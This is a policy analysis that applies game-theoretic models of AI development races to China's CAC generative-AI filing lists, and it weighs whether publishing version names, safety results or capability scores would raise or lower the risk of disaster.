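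A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

The model has three information conditions:

- No information: teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.
- Private information: each team knows only its own capability.
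- Public information: every team knows every team's capability.

In each condition, the teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams with no information choose complete safety in equilibrium, because the better chance of winning from a small cut in safety would not outweigh the added risk.

When each team knows only its own capability, a team of capability x chooses safety x/2, so weak teams take the biggest risks. A weak team rarely wins, so low safety seldom harms it, while each small cut in safety improves its chances of winning.

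With public information, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The rival could overtake it with any safety level below 0.2, and would rather do that than lose. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the rival can't get ahead even with no precautions.

The table gives the chance of disaster for three pairs of teams, and the average over all possible pairs.

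| Capabilities of leader and rival | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 70% |
| Average | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about themselves and one another, though they note that public information is sometimes safer than private information. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the average danger is 0% with no information, 56% with private information and 42% with public information. Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, but AI companies constantly test their own systems, so the realistic choice is between private and public information.

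### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They model two states and let the weaker one win by luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 beats state 2 is:

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". When m is low, luck matters a lot. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the earlier model, in which the state with the better score always wins. If two equally capable states start at the same safety level and one cuts its level by 0.1, that state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% at m = 1, but to 73% at m = 10.

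Public knowledge leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. In the main numerical example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. Under public information, most of the danger comes from close races, where luck most reduces the reward for cutting corners.

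Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of that race. But accurate information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. The launch was public evidence that the race was close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These cases don't test the argument, because many other things also drove both races.

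It therefore matters whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when people expect rapid progress and know which steps will produce it. In 2023 they thought human-level AI was decades away. By September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies were calling for slower development so that safety research could catch up, which suggests that they expect fast progress. I think AI is closer to a decisive race than it was in 2023, which strengthens the worry about publishing capabilities. But several companies can sell similar AI systems at the same time, so coming second is less disastrous than it is in either theoretical model.

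### Delays and warnings

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, start from those calls for slower development and ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. Both companies lose everything in a disaster, and the risk grows as the best AI moves further ahead of safety research. Each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its model, so either can race in secret until it deploys. If safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, six months of undetected racing gives a lead equal to three months of work at full speed.

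A delay in seeing each other's progress matters only at intermediate levels of risk, where the companies can hold back from racing only if the delay is short. When the risk is low, they race even if there is no delay. When it is high enough, they can hold back however long the delay is.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies in which a company that stops can't start again, and its rival finds out after a random delay. It shows that slow news can make endless racing self-sustaining. But faster news isn't always better if each company suspects that its rival would never stop, because quick news tempts each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping at the same time. In one example with low trust, the companies can stop together if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time, and stopping first makes sense if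 it is shorter than about 0.6. At delays in between, both companies always race until disaster.

The companies in these models can't choose what to reveal, but the laboratory in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) can choose whether to publish proof that its AI is dangerous. The warning helps others protect themselves, but it is also a sign that the laboratory is ahead. In the main example, a rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. When laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, the share falls to 8%, because the most advanced laboratories no longer have to choose between a public warning and silence. The numbers are invented, so only the direction of the change is informative.

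### What changes when the information is a filing list

The models assume that rivals learn about capability or something closely tied to it. The CAC's lists show that a product exists, but often months after the company finished it, and they normally leave out later versions. No published study seems to have examined whether the lists have changed any company's behaviour, so the analysis below is inference from the models and the contents of the entries.

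The lists probably do little to change what companies believe about the leading developers. Everyone in the industry already knows that Alibaba and DeepSeek have strong models, and a routine filing hardly moved the estimate in the earlier Bayes example. Sputnik publicly demonstrated what Soviet engineers could do, whereas an entry in the lists only records that a filing was made. For a rival that relied on the lists alone, the race would therefore stay close to the private-information condition.

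For the same reason, the lists would be of little use to companies that wanted to slow down together. A developer that had paused and one that was training a much better version of a filed model could both go a year without a new entry. In the terms of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals would discover that a company had been racing only when it deployed the new model, or through some other source.

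New entrants and new kinds of product are the main exception, because a first filing can reveal them. This could speed up competition over ordinary products, such as phone assistants, but it gives rivals much less reason to cut safety work on the most capable models.

Large totals could do more harm than individual entries. A politician abroad could easily mistake the CAC's 1,245 filed services for 1,245 rivals close to the frontier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with private information, e = 1 and μ = 2, a team that believes it has one rival chooses safety of x/2, while a team that believes it has four chooses x/5. If two teams both wrongly believed that five teams were racing, the average chance of disaster would rise from 33% to 73%, even though their capabilities had not changed.

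*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which, above a critical number of firms, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. A reader who mistakes filed services for serious contenders could wrongly conclude that the industry has passed this number and that restraint is hopeless.

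The missile gap shows that a government can act on an inflated estimate. But a laboratory with experts who follow Chinese AI would probably give the totals little weight. The false impression is more likely to affect speeches and budgets than engineers' decisions about testing.

The third effect comes from the confidential file, which can tell the Chinese state more about each company's model than the company's rivals can learn. None of these race models includes a regulator with that advantage. The state could calm a race, for example by telling a worried company that it wasn't behind. It could also encourage the company to hurry, or favour one developer over the others. There is no public evidence that the CAC uses filing data in any of these ways.

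The state is also a competitor in the race that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. If Chinese leaders learned from the filings how capable their country's AI was, China would move from the no-information condition towards private information. In that model, when both states learn their own capability, the risk stays the same or rises. The change is probably small, since the security assessment hardly measures capability and officials have other ways to learn about Chinese companies.

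*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a Chinese law article, proposes a mechanism for government agencies to share filing information. Sharing could make supervision more consistent, but companies would learn no more about one another, and each additional agency with access could leak their secrets.

### The case for publishing more

More detailed public disclosure could correct mistaken fears of being behind. If the CAC gave every major version the same capability test and published the scores, a company that had overestimated a rival could see its error and stop rushing. A foreign government could see that most of the 1,245 services were far from the frontier.

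But the same scores would also reveal close races, which are the dangerous ones when a race is decisive. Nobody can know until the scores come out whether they will show a close race. This objection is weaker for models already on sale, because rivals can test those themselves and will often know that a race is close. Published scores for these models would mostly add information about products that nobody had bothered to test, which are more likely to be weak.

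Disclosure could also let outsiders check safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that cuts its precautions suffers for it only if there is a disaster. If researchers could see each version's safety results and repeat the tests, a company that cut precautions might lose customers or face questions from regulators before anything went wrong. That would make cutting them less attractive, even in a close race. 刘 criticises the algorithm filing for its lack of public disclosure and sees the filing system as a way to control the risks of algorithms and protect citizens' rights. Those aims are good reasons for disclosure whether or not there is a race.

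But publishing the results of the current content tests would achieve little of this. A company could tune its model to do well on questions it had written itself. Outside checks would need the same tests for every company, and those tests would also have to measure dangerous capabilities.

### The case against

The strongest worry is that better information would push rivals to compete harder. There is some evidence that AI companies react quickly to news of one another's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Published evidence of a jump in a model's hacking ability could plausibly have a similar effect, and would be firmer than a rumour.

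This worry depends partly on when test results are published. Rivals learn little from results released with a product that they couldn't soon learn by using it. Results published during the Chinese review, while the model was still unavailable, would give rivals a head start of several months. The case for publishing at launch is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing at submission.

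Ding also finds that a public warning reduces the overall risk, even though it may provoke a rival, if the laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would publish only if the warning lowered that risk. This result depends on the warning being voluntary. If the law forced every laboratory in the main example to publish its dangerous findings, the advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent, so each finding would be a stronger sign of progress and the rival would speed up every time.

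This is an argument for sending detailed results on dangerous capabilities to officials or independent evaluators first. China already has a confidential channel, but such results don't enter it through the security assessment, and the filing rules contain no known requirement to pass warnings to people who could act on them.

Publishing the confidential file would also expose trade secrets, because it would show rivals where a developer got its data and which skills it was trying to improve. If companies expected the CAC to publish these documents, they would probably write them as vaguely as they could, so the regulator would learn less too.

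Most of the useful information, such as a version name, a release date or a score on a common safety test, reveals very little about how a company built its model. A safety score can embarrass a company without exposing a trade secret. It is harder to decide whether to publish results on dangerous capabilities, because a detailed account of what a model can do may help both competitors and criminals.

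On balance, the models give little reason to object to publishing version names and safety results at launch. They give more reason for caution about publishing capability scores for unreleased AI systems, especially if the leading companies are closely matched.

### Measuring the effect

The CAC dates its notices, so researchers could test some of this by checking whether companies changed their release plans soon after a rival's first filing appeared. Ding warns that such a study has to compare a company's actions with its existing schedule, and separate a push for more capable AI from purely defensive measures. Most companies keep their schedules secret, which makes the comparison difficult.

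The timing of the two phone lists could easily be misread as evidence that Honor responded to its rivals' approvals. The second list, which includes what appears to be an Honor service, was published on 23 September 2026, ten weeks after the first. If the review took at least two months, Honor must have submitted its service by 23 July, only eight days after the first list. It had almost certainly started work on the product before the first list came out.
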